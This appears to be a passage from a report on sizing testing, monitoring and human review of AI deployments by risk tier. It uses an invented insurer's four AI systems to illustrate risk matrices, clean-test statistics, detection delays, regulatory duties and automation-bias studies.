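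A sensible compromise is to let severity set a minimum tier and use the other factors only to raise it. The flight tool would then start near the top whatever its other scores, while the meeting tool could still move up if it handled medical records. HAIF similarly caps high-consequence work at Tier 2, even when the AI's capability is mature.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

The most familiar two-way table is the risk matrix, which combines the likelihood of an event with its consequence. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Many pairs get the same rating even though one risk is far larger, and a matrix can even assign the higher rating to the smaller risk.

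The Australian government's matrix for AI shows how the factors can be combined into a tier. The matrix also appears in *Risk assessment for use of AI*, part of the government's policy material.

| Consequence | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| Major | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
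| Minor | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Insignificant | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

To test it with numbers, suppose the insurer defines "rare" as a chance below 5% a year, "unlikely" as 5% to 20%, "possible" as 20% to 50%, "likely" as 50% to 90%, and "almost certain" as above 90%. A loss is insignificant below $10,000, minor up to $100,000, moderate up to $1 million, major up to $10 million, and severe above that. These thresholds and the four risks below are invented, and the risks were chosen to show the problem.

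| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C gives wrong opening hours and the insurer compensates callers | 95% | $1,000 | $950 | Medium |
| A mixes up two customers' medical files | 4% | $900,000 | $36,000 | Low |
| D pays a batch of claims twice | 92% | $110,000 | $101,200 | High |
| B misapplies a clause to thousands of policies | 19% | $9 million | $1,710,000 | Medium |

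B's risk is about 17 times D's, and A's is 38 times C's, yet the matrix rates B below D and A below C. Of the six possible pairs, it ranks three correctly, the same number that flipping a coin for each pair would get right on average. It ranks these two pairs the wrong way round and gives the remaining pair the same rating.

In this example, the larger losses are mostly less likely. Cox warns that risk matrices do worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated in this way, and can then produce worse-than-random decisions. Many AI risks probably have this pattern, with frequent small mistakes and rare disasters.

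Choosing better colours for the cells cannot remove the problem entirely. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains the proofs, points out that risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve, because a higher probability balances a smaller loss. Matrix cells are rectangles, so these curves cut through them, and two risks with the same expected loss can get different ratings.

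Cox derives conditions that a matrix must meet to separate its highest risks from its lowest. A high cell must not share an edge with a low one, and no high cell may lie in the bottom row or the left-hand column. The Australian matrix meets both conditions. Cox then adds two assumptions and derives stricter conditions, under which every cell in the bottom row and left-hand column should be low and no cell in the second column from the left should be high. The Australian matrix fails these because it rates a severe harm as high if it is unlikely and as medium if it is rare.

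That failure may be deliberate. In Cox's conditions, risk is probability multiplied by impact, but a government may reasonably want extra scrutiny of a possible disaster even when its expected loss is small. However, "rare" has no lower limit in the matrix, so a severe harm is at least a medium risk no matter how unlikely it is. Under the pilot's rules, any team that could imagine a severe harm had to complete the full assessment or change its plans.

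A review of oil and gas papers in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most coloured their risk matrices inconsistently, and that some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

#### Rating more than one outcome

Users of a matrix must also decide which outcome to rate. B might cause a moderate, major or severe harm, each with a different probability. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) addresses the same difficulty in weather forecasting. In one example, moderate, severe and extreme rain each have a 9% chance. The forecaster issues no warning because no single outcome reaches the required 10%. Another forecast, with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, does trigger a warning, even though the first forecast had a 27% chance of at least moderate rain.

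Their remedy is to rate the chance of moderate rain or worse, then severe rain or worse, then extreme rain. The forecaster marks one cell for each, and the highest warning level applies. The insurer could do the same for B by estimating the chance of at least moderate harm, at least major harm and severe harm. This would stop assessors from lowering a rating by splitting one danger into several unlikely outcomes, but it would not prevent the reversals in the example above, because those come from the width of the cells.

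### Sorting and measuring

Critics of matrices often want to replace them with calculation. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessment, using ranges of values and probability distributions instead of grades. The insurer should do this for D. It has hundreds of payments a day and knows what each error costs, so it has no reason to convert good numbers into grades.

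Defenders of matrices usually say they are for sorting, not measurement. An insurer with 200 AI deployments may only need to choose 20 for detailed study this month, and a rough grade that takes ten minutes can be good enough for that. In its military standard, the Department of Defense likewise states that its software table "is not an assessment of risk" and uses it only to choose the minimum work that engineers must do to assess the risk properly.

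The defence is strongest where nobody has reliable probabilities, as with most new AI systems. A made-up probability with two decimal places is no better than the word "unlikely" and is easier to mistake for knowledge. Tables that leave likelihood out, like the medical and military ones, avoid Cox's reversals in one sense, because they are not meant to rank expected losses. But without that ranking, it is harder to show that a particular cell is wrong.

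But sorting can also go wrong. If the insurer studied only its high-rated risks, it would examine D's duplicate payments and miss B's misapplied clause, which could cost 17 times as much. If the assessor had put the chance of B's error at 21% instead of 19%, the rating would have been high. To guard against this, the insurer can check whether a slightly different estimate would change the rating and, if so, use the higher rating. It should also keep the ratings out of its budget calculations, since Cox concludes that the categories can't be used to divide money effectively among safeguards.

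## Testing and monitoring set by tier

A tier affects oversight only if the organisation attaches work to it, such as tests to pass before launch, cases to check once the system is in use, and dates for repeating both. Governments have published lists of duties for each class of system, but these mostly specify who must review and approve a system, so the organisation still has to decide how much testing to do.

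### Duties in Canada and the EU

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets duties for the four levels that Canada's questionnaire produces. The table follows the directive's 2023 text, with details on peer review from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
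|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A person | A person |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |
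| Bias tests and outcome monitoring | Required | Required | Required | Required |

The invented scores in the previous section put A and D at Level II and B and C at Level III. All four would need a peer review. D could keep paying claims by itself, and B already leaves the decision to a handler. C would break the rules if its answers counted as decisions, because nobody at the insurer hears them first.

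The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. An earlier draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rows on peer review and final decisions much the same. It proposed testing for accuracy as well as bias, and recording every complaint, unexpected effect and human override. An override log would give the insurer easy-to-collect evidence about B, although few overrides could mean either that the advice is good or that handlers are inattentive.

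The last row of the table is the same at every level because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists testing and monitoring outcomes among its baseline duties. But it suggests reviewing the impact assessment more often at Levels III and IV, or when a system handles many cases or its environment changes quickly.

The EU's AI Act has a single set of duties for high-risk systems, which will apply to the uses in Annex III from December 2027:

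- **Risk management.** The provider must identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life and test it against metrics and thresholds set beforehand.
- **Logging.** The system must record events automatically, and the provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- **Accuracy.** The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider states in the instructions.
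- **Post-market monitoring.** The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. It must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them.

These duties do not apply to a system just outside the high-risk class, whereas a Canadian department must test and monitor even a Level I system. The Act does not specify an appropriate level of accuracy. Technical standards should supply more detail, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges that delays in preparing them made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit some duties for products covered by safety laws that protect people at least as well.

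### Influence and consequence in the FDA's draft

The FDA has proposed a way to decide how much evidence a model needs. Its draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products* (2025) covers models whose output helps show that a drug is safe, effective or well made.

A company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. It then grades the model's risk by model influence, which is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is the seriousness of the harm if the decision is wrong. The company needs more rigorous evidence for a riskier model.

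In one of the FDA's examples, a model decides which trial participants can go home, instead of staying in hospital, after a dose of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. The model's risk is high because it alone determines the decision and a mistake could kill someone. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume is also dangerous, but the manufacturer independently measures a sample of vials before release, so the model's risk is medium.

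If the evidence falls short, the company can collect more, add controls, change the model or give the model less influence. For example, the insurer could reduce B's influence by having a doctor assess each claim without seeing B's advice, and could then justify fewer tests. A handler who reads B's recommendation first is a weaker second source, because the recommendation may sway the handler.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance has no table that converts a grade into a number of tests. The agency encourages companies to discuss their plans with it early. Even final FDA guidance is not binding, and anyone relying on the draft should check whether a final version has replaced it.

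### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The rule explains Srivastava's trial counts of about 300 tests without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

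A small test with no failures is therefore weak evidence that the failure rate is low. In Srivastava's invented refund-agent example, testers try 25 times to make the agent complete an unauthorised refund. None of the attempts succeeds, but the failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%, so the agent has not met its 10% limit. After a new control is added and 60 more attempts fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is 6.0% and the agent passes. These bounds are slightly higher than 3/n because Srivastava uses a stricter interval.

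Good systems can also fail to meet the rule. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 cases has one-tenth the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. A firm that expects an occasional failure should plan a larger test.

| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | About 3,000 |
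| 1 | 4.7/n | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | About 7,800 |

The team has to choose the limit and the number of tests beforehand. If it keeps adding tests until the result passes, its chance of approving a bad system rises above 5%. It also can't fix the one case that failed and rerun the same 3,000 tests, because it would then have adjusted the system to fit those tests.

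The insurer should set the limit according to the number of errors it can accept. B makes 400 recommendations a day, or 146,000 a year, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would allow 146 failures a year. If the insurer could accept only ten, it would need a rate below 1 in 14,600 and about 43,800 tests without a failure. It could get those tests by replaying 110 days of closed claims, but if an expert needed ten minutes to judge each answer, the marking would take one person about four years. Testing alone is rarely enough for the most serious errors.

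### When the test set differs from real use

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent, that the markers recognise every failure, and that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet. Any of these assumptions can be false without the result showing it.

If the insurer makes 3,000 tests by rewording 100 claim files 30 times each, and B gets either every version of a file right or every version wrong, the tests contain only 100 independent cases, which raises the bound from 0.1% to 3%. If markers miss half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

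A mismatch between the test set and real use can do more damage. Suppose B fails on 1 in 10,000 routine claims and 1 in 50 complex ones, and the insurer's limit is 1 in 1,000. Complex claims make up 1% of the test set, but 20% of real claims after the insurer starts selling cover for rare diseases. B's overall failure rate is then about 1 in 3,300 on the test set, which is within the limit, but about 1 in 245 in real use, which is roughly four times the limit.

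| | Test set | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of complex claims | 1% | 20% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.03% | 0.41% |
| Compared with the limit of 0.1% | Well below | Four times higher |

B has a 41% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, although it will fail four times as often as the limit allows. More tests of the same mixture would not correct this. The insurer has to calculate a separate bound on the failure rate for complex claims. The test set has only 30 of these, so passing all 30 shows only that B fails on fewer than about one in ten. Showing that B meets the 1 in 1,000 limit on complex claims would take 3,000 of them.

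Averages taken during use have the same weakness. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) warns that a system with 87% average accuracy may handle routine work well and fail unpredictably on the complex cases that carry the most risk. Fraudsters make the problem worse because they look for the inputs that the insurer did not test.

### What a sample finds, and when

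Monitoring can reveal problems that the tests missed, but often only after many errors. Suppose C handles 2,000 calls a day and gives a seriously wrong answer in 1 of every 1,000, or two a day. If staff check a random 5% of calls, they check 100 a day and take ten days on average to find the first error. By then C has made about 20.

The delay can be much longer than average. Staff have a 37% chance of seeing no error in the first ten days and a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 30 days, by which time C has made about 60 errors.

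The number of errors before the first detection depends only on how thorough the checking is:

average errors up to the first one found = 1 / (share of cases checked × share of errors that checkers catch)

This formula includes neither the number of calls nor the error rate. If C's error rate rose tenfold, staff would find an error after one day instead of ten, but C would still have made about 20 errors by then. The table uses the original error rate.

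| Share of calls checked | Checkers catch every error | Checkers catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 errors, 10 days | 40 errors, 20 days |
| 20% | 5 errors, 2.5 days | 10 errors, 5 days |
| 100% | 1 error, half a day | 2 errors, 1 day |

The insurer can do better without hiring anyone if it knows where errors are likely. Suppose half of C's errors occur in the 200 daily calls about treatment. If staff used all 100 checks on those calls, they would find an error every two days on average, by which time C would have made about four. But they would never find errors in the other 1,800 calls. If they kept 20 of the 100 checks for a random sample of those, they would find an error there only about once every 90 days, though they would have a chance of noticing a sudden rise.

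### Detection must be faster than the harm

Finding an error helps the affected customer only if somebody can still correct it. Suppose B recommends a wrong refusal, the handler accepts it, and the patient will lose her place for treatment in 14 days. If the insurer checks all refusals once a week, an error can wait up to seven days for a check. If staff then need three days to reverse the decision, the longest delay is ten days and she keeps her place. A monthly check could find the same error after she has lost it. So the rule for each kind of error is:

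longest wait for a check + time to respond < time until the harm becomes irreversible

C can break this rule no matter how often staff check its calls, because a caller who is wrongly told she has no cover may cancel an operation the same afternoon. The insurer would have to stop the wrong answer beforehand, for example by having C pass all questions about refused cover to a person. A 5% random sample also misses about 95% of errors. It mainly protects later customers, by showing the insurer that something needs fixing.

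For harms that build up, the insurer can base the deadline on the total loss it can accept. If D makes six wrong payments a day at $800 each, the insurer loses $4,800 a day. With a limit of $25,000, it has about five days to notice the fault and stop D.

Srivastava calculates the value of monitoring by multiplying three probabilities: that someone detects a failure, that they act in time once they detect it, and that their action contains it. In an invented example, these are at best 90%, 80% and 80%. Their product is 58%, so even fairly good monitoring leaves at least 42% of the harm. If nobody can act in time, the second probability is zero and monitoring prevents no harm, even if it detects every failure.

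The calculation assumes that contained failures do no harm and that monitoring is as likely to catch a harmful failure as a harmless one. If monitoring mostly catches harmless failures, such as misspelled names, more than 42% of the harm remains.

### Sorting alerts by severity

Monitoring software can produce more alerts than staff can read. Boston and colleagues sort alerts into four severity levels, adapted from the military standard, and attach a response to each level.

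| Level | Effect of the failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1: catastrophic | Compromises the whole process | Escalate at once and stop automated processing |
| L2: critical | Produces materially wrong results or misses significant findings | A person reviews it before anyone relies on the result |
| L3: marginal | Produces poorer but usable results | Check a sample periodically |
| L4: negligible | Has little effect | Handle automatically or defer |

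One test of the method used an early-stage agent for checking company accounts, which had two known faults in how its parts fitted together. The agent processed documents from 100 fictional companies both with and without a planted error, and from 20 more without one, for 220 runs in all. The monitors produced 10,453 alerts. The system sent the 243 L2 alerts to people and left the 10,210 L3 alerts to automated tracking, so people had to read about one alert in 43.

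The 43-fold saving is a poor measure of how well the method works. Of the 243 alerts that went to people, 220 arose because the simulator counted hidden files as documents and so expected 20 where there were 10, which leaves only 23. The researchers had also assigned a severity to each monitor beforehand, so the experiment could not show whether serious errors were hidden among the L3 alerts. No alert reached L1 or L4, and the L3 alerts did not get the periodic human sampling that the scheme requires.

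The monitors also failed to reveal the planted errors, because their alerts looked the same whether or not the documents contained one. The agent was reading every type of document as an invoice, which alone produced 10,057 alerts and hid subtler problems. Boston and colleagues conclude that firms should start monitoring early, because monitoring will first find faults in how the system is put together. The experiment supports this for one agent whose faults affected every run. The researchers also predict that the same monitors will detect individual errors once engineers have repaired such faults, but this remains untested.

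### Review dates and evidence that expires

A tier can set how often people look for problems, as well as the response to each alert. Srivastava's R-BED method has four monitoring tiers, with T1 the strictest.

| Tier | Check of automated signals | Human review | Retest of safeguards | Longest authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| T2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
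| T3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Twice a year | 365 days |
| T4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

A deployment with a serious inherent consequence goes into T1 if its safeguards lack measured results, its evidence is out of date, or harm might occur before detection. Once the team has resolved all three problems, the deployment can move to T2, but it can never go below T2 if its harm would be severe or irreversible. B would therefore start in T1 with weekly human reviews and could move to T2, where the reviews are monthly.

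Even a daily check is too slow for C's wrong answers, so these intervals alone do not satisfy the detection rule. Srivastava also requires evidence that each monitor works faster than the harm it is meant to detect. If staff cannot keep up, the organisation must list the checks it has not funded rather than move deployments to a lower tier, and it keeps some capacity for random audits.

R-BED also gives test results an expiry date. Each result comes with a record of the parts the team tested, such as the model, prompts, tools and permissions, and how much the result depends on each. When a part changes, the record determines what happens to the result.

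| How much the result depends on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Result no longer valid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

If the insurer's supplier replaced the model behind D, the insurer's test of D's judgment would no longer count. A test showing that the payment system itself blocks transfers over the limit might still count, because that block does not depend on the model. The insurer would therefore not have to repeat every test after every change. But the method has no rule for small changes that add up, so twenty minor edits to D's prompt could each be treated as a patch.

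The way a system is used can also change while its software stays the same. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts a change in the people a system affects as a significant modification, which calls for an updated impact assessment. That would cover the insurer's new customers with rare diseases. The guide exempts retraining that does not significantly affect how a system works, although a department may need to run tests to find out whether the retraining had such an effect.

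Srivastava describes R-BED's intervals as illustrative defaults, and nobody has tested whether monitoring by consequence prevents more harm than monitoring whatever fails most often.

### Loosening oversight in Utah

In a state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how oversight loosens in stages. The 3/n rule shows how much evidence each stage could provide if physicians found no errors.

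| Patients | Physician's role | Upper bound on the error rate if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | 3% after 100 patients |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | 0.6% after 500 patients |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Falls slowly, depending on the sample's size |

A record with no errors is still compatible with an error rate as high as one in 33 patients when physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, and one in 167 when they stop reviewing every case. If physicians had found three errors among the first 500 patients, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.6%. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500.

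Those bounds may be acceptable for acne because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so most errors should be mild and easy to reverse. The same thresholds would be far too low for blood thinners, where one wrong dose in 167 could kill people. A regulator reusing Utah's stages for another drug should therefore recalculate the thresholds based on the harm an error could cause.

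The weekly sample adds evidence slowly. If the AI treated 400 patients a week and a physician checked 20, reaching 3,000 clean cases would take another 125 weeks. With 5% of patients checked, about 20 on average would receive a wrong prescription by the time the physician found one.

The number of cases is a better basis for loosening oversight than time alone. For example, a tool that handled 20 cases in each of HAIF's first three work cycles could leave the strictest tier after only 60 clean cases, when the upper bound on its error rate is still 5%. D makes 600 payments a day and could reach 3,000 clean cases in five days, but those days might include no public holiday, price change or organised fraud. The insurer should require both a minimum number of clean payments and enough time for D to meet unusual conditions.

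## Human review: when a person in the loop reduces errors

Most schemes add a person at high tiers. Canada requires a human to make the final decision from Level III up, and HAIF has someone review everything the AI produces at Tier 2. Both rules depend on this person catching mistakes. Srivastava and Sah assumed an 85% catch rate in their lending example.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, and judges its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a handler's signature on a refusal letter is little evidence of effective oversight until somebody knows how many wrong refusals the handler stops.

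### Four points at which a person can step in

A person can approve an output before it takes effect, stop a system while it runs, check its work afterwards, or hear an appeal from someone it has affected.

| Type of review | Example at the insurer | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before effect | A handler signs or rejects B's refusal | A single mistake that the file reveals | Bias that shows only across many cases |
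| Power to stop | A supervisor halts D's payments | A fault that repeats | The first errors, and isolated ones |
| Check afterwards | An auditor samples C's calls | Patterns across customers | Harm that is already irreversible |
| Appeal | A customer contests a refusal | Mistakes about facts missing from the file | Errors that nobody notices or contests |

A person who can stop a system helps only if they notice a problem in time. In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in the United States. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision.

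Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which uses the results of many cases to redesign or retrain a system. Some errors are visible only in the combined results. If B wrongly recommends refusing 12% of valid claims from older customers and 4% from everyone else, each refusal may look reasonable to the handler who signs it. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, reports an experiment in which recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow an AI's recommendations whether or not it was programmed for fairness.

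Appeals give the insurer information it lacks, such as a customer's proof that she paid her premium on time. But a sick customer may not have the energy to appeal, and people rarely contest a payment made to them by mistake.

### What a reviewer needs

Srivastava says a reviewer must have information, time, competence, authority and independence. A handler who lacks any one of these may sign B's refusals without being able to improve them.

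A reviewer with access to the file may still miss or misread the information in it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether a warning sign is available, whether the reviewer notices it and whether the reviewer interprets it correctly. A claims handler may overlook a payment date on page 40, or see it but not know that the policy allows an extra month to pay. Competence also varies by question. A handler who can check a date probably can't judge whether a cancer drug was medically necessary.

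A handler has authority if they can reject the recommendation without a manager's permission. They are independent if they form their judgment separately from B's and no bonus depends on their agreeing with it. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, rejects the assumption that human operators will always have "fitting intentions".

The EU's AI Act turns some of these conditions into duties for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, a provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires reviewers to be independent of the business unit whose decisions they check.

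Article 14 also aims to protect fundamental rights, which makes a reviewer's success harder to measure. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, use hiring as an example and ask whether a reviewer must follow the provider's interpretation of fairness. If nobody agrees on the right answer, it is hard to show that the system led the reviewer to a wrong one. They conclude that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove this in law.

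### Do reviewers catch wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes cases where people follow bad advice from cases where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI system, affected 27 radiologists' readings of 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

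The AI was simulated and had a high error rate, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The experiment also compared good suggestions with bad ones rather than with no suggestion, so the gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm from bad advice.

A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), did include readings without AI. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme examined 60 cases on their own and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

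These readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, coped with false alarms but not with cancers the tool failed to flag. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' suggestion that vendors concentrate on reducing missed cancers. Adding prompts takes up reading time, though, since cases with four or more took 34 seconds to read and cases with none took 25. The sample was small, and the tool was wrong in almost half of the selected cases, so the effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary screening. Deployment A could have the same weakness, because when a summary leaves out a fact, the handler has nothing to check.

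#### Advice from language models

Written advice from language models can mislead experts too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Physicians offered unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, while those offered recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

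Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer skin-disease questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

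The citations may not fully explain that difference, since a physician already persuaded by the answer may have judged its sources more kindly. Still, it is a reason for caution about B, which gives reasons for each refusal. A refusal that quotes a real policy clause but misapplies it may be harder to catch than one with no reasons.

#### Why the reported rates differ so much

Some studies report that AI help makes judgments worse far less often. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, accuracy fell after AI help in only 0.6% of observations, according to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts gave up a correct judgment to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%.

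These percentages are shares of all cases, including those where the advice was correct and could not have misled anyone. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%. But in the 48 decisions where the physician was right and the model wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times, or 35%. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports a similar figure from Milan, where radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. An insurer that wants to know how well its handlers protect against B's errors needs a rate calculated only from cases where the advice was wrong.

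Expertise and realistic tasks seem to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several studies with automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task, while the four studies without it all gave experts suitable work. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI's false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23% but made no difference to very experienced readers. The experienced readers in the British study still missed cancers that the AI had missed, so experience may protect better against false alarms than against omissions.

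### When the team does worse than the AI

A reviewer who catches some errors can still reduce accuracy by overruling correct outputs. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, using standard deviations to make different tests comparable. People with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

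Whether people and AI did better together depended heavily on which was better alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

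*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial from the same year in which doctors working with AI made better diagnoses than doctors using conventional resources, but did not outperform the AI alone. If models keep improving, human approval will lower average accuracy on more tasks.

The insurer may still have good reason to keep its handlers. An average counts a wrong refusal of glasses and a wrong refusal of chemotherapy equally, and a handler who mainly catches the second kind may be worth keeping despite some lost accuracy on the first. Handlers may also have information that B lacks, for example because a customer has just telephoned. But the insurer has to show that its handlers improve the decisions.

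#### Ways to make review work better

Reviewers may need to learn when the system is wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When people received explanations but didn't learn the correct answers, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people received both, the pair did better by 0.30, although that estimate is uncertain. None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so it may not have caused the difference. The insurer could test feedback cheaply by telling handlers which of their decisions customers later overturned.

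Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgment. Asking handlers to decide first would reduce that effect, but they would then have to assess the whole claim themselves, so B would save them much less time.

Breast screening uses two independent readers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) reports a retrospective study of 50,000 women in which AI replaced the second reader and people settled the cases that needed arbitration. The results were no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of 5%. The insurer could similarly have a handler and B assess serious claims separately, and send any disagreements to a senior colleague.

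Warnings about particular cases take less effort. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians consulted ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The method would help less with mistakes that all the models share.

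### The staffing sum

Suppose B grows to 2,000 recommendations a day and a proper check takes three minutes. The checks then take 100 hours a day. If each reviewer can concentrate on claims for six hours a day, the insurer needs 17 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and illness.

Now suppose the insurer hires five reviewers and gives each a quota of 400 claims a day, which leaves 54 seconds per claim. Together they could check 600 claims properly and approve the other 1,400 unread, or skim all of them. The table assumes that B makes 40 mistakes a day, that a proper check catches 80% of them, and that approving a claim unread catches none. In the last column, the insurer drops the quota and chooses 600 claims to check, which contain 30 of the 40 mistakes.

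| | 17 reviewers | 5 reviewers with a quota | 5 reviewers, riskiest 600 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims properly checked | 2,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Approvals on record | 2,000 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Mistakes caught | 32 | About 10 | 24 |
| Mistakes that get through | 8 | About 30 | 16 |

The quota produces the same paperwork as full staffing but lets nearly four times as many mistakes through. The last option catches more than twice as many mistakes as the quota with the same staff, and it makes clear that nobody reviewed 1,400 of the claims. It would not satisfy a rule that a person must decide every case. Srivastava treats a shortage of reviewers as a reason to refer the deployment to a higher authority, who could limit B's volume until the insurer has hired enough reviewers.

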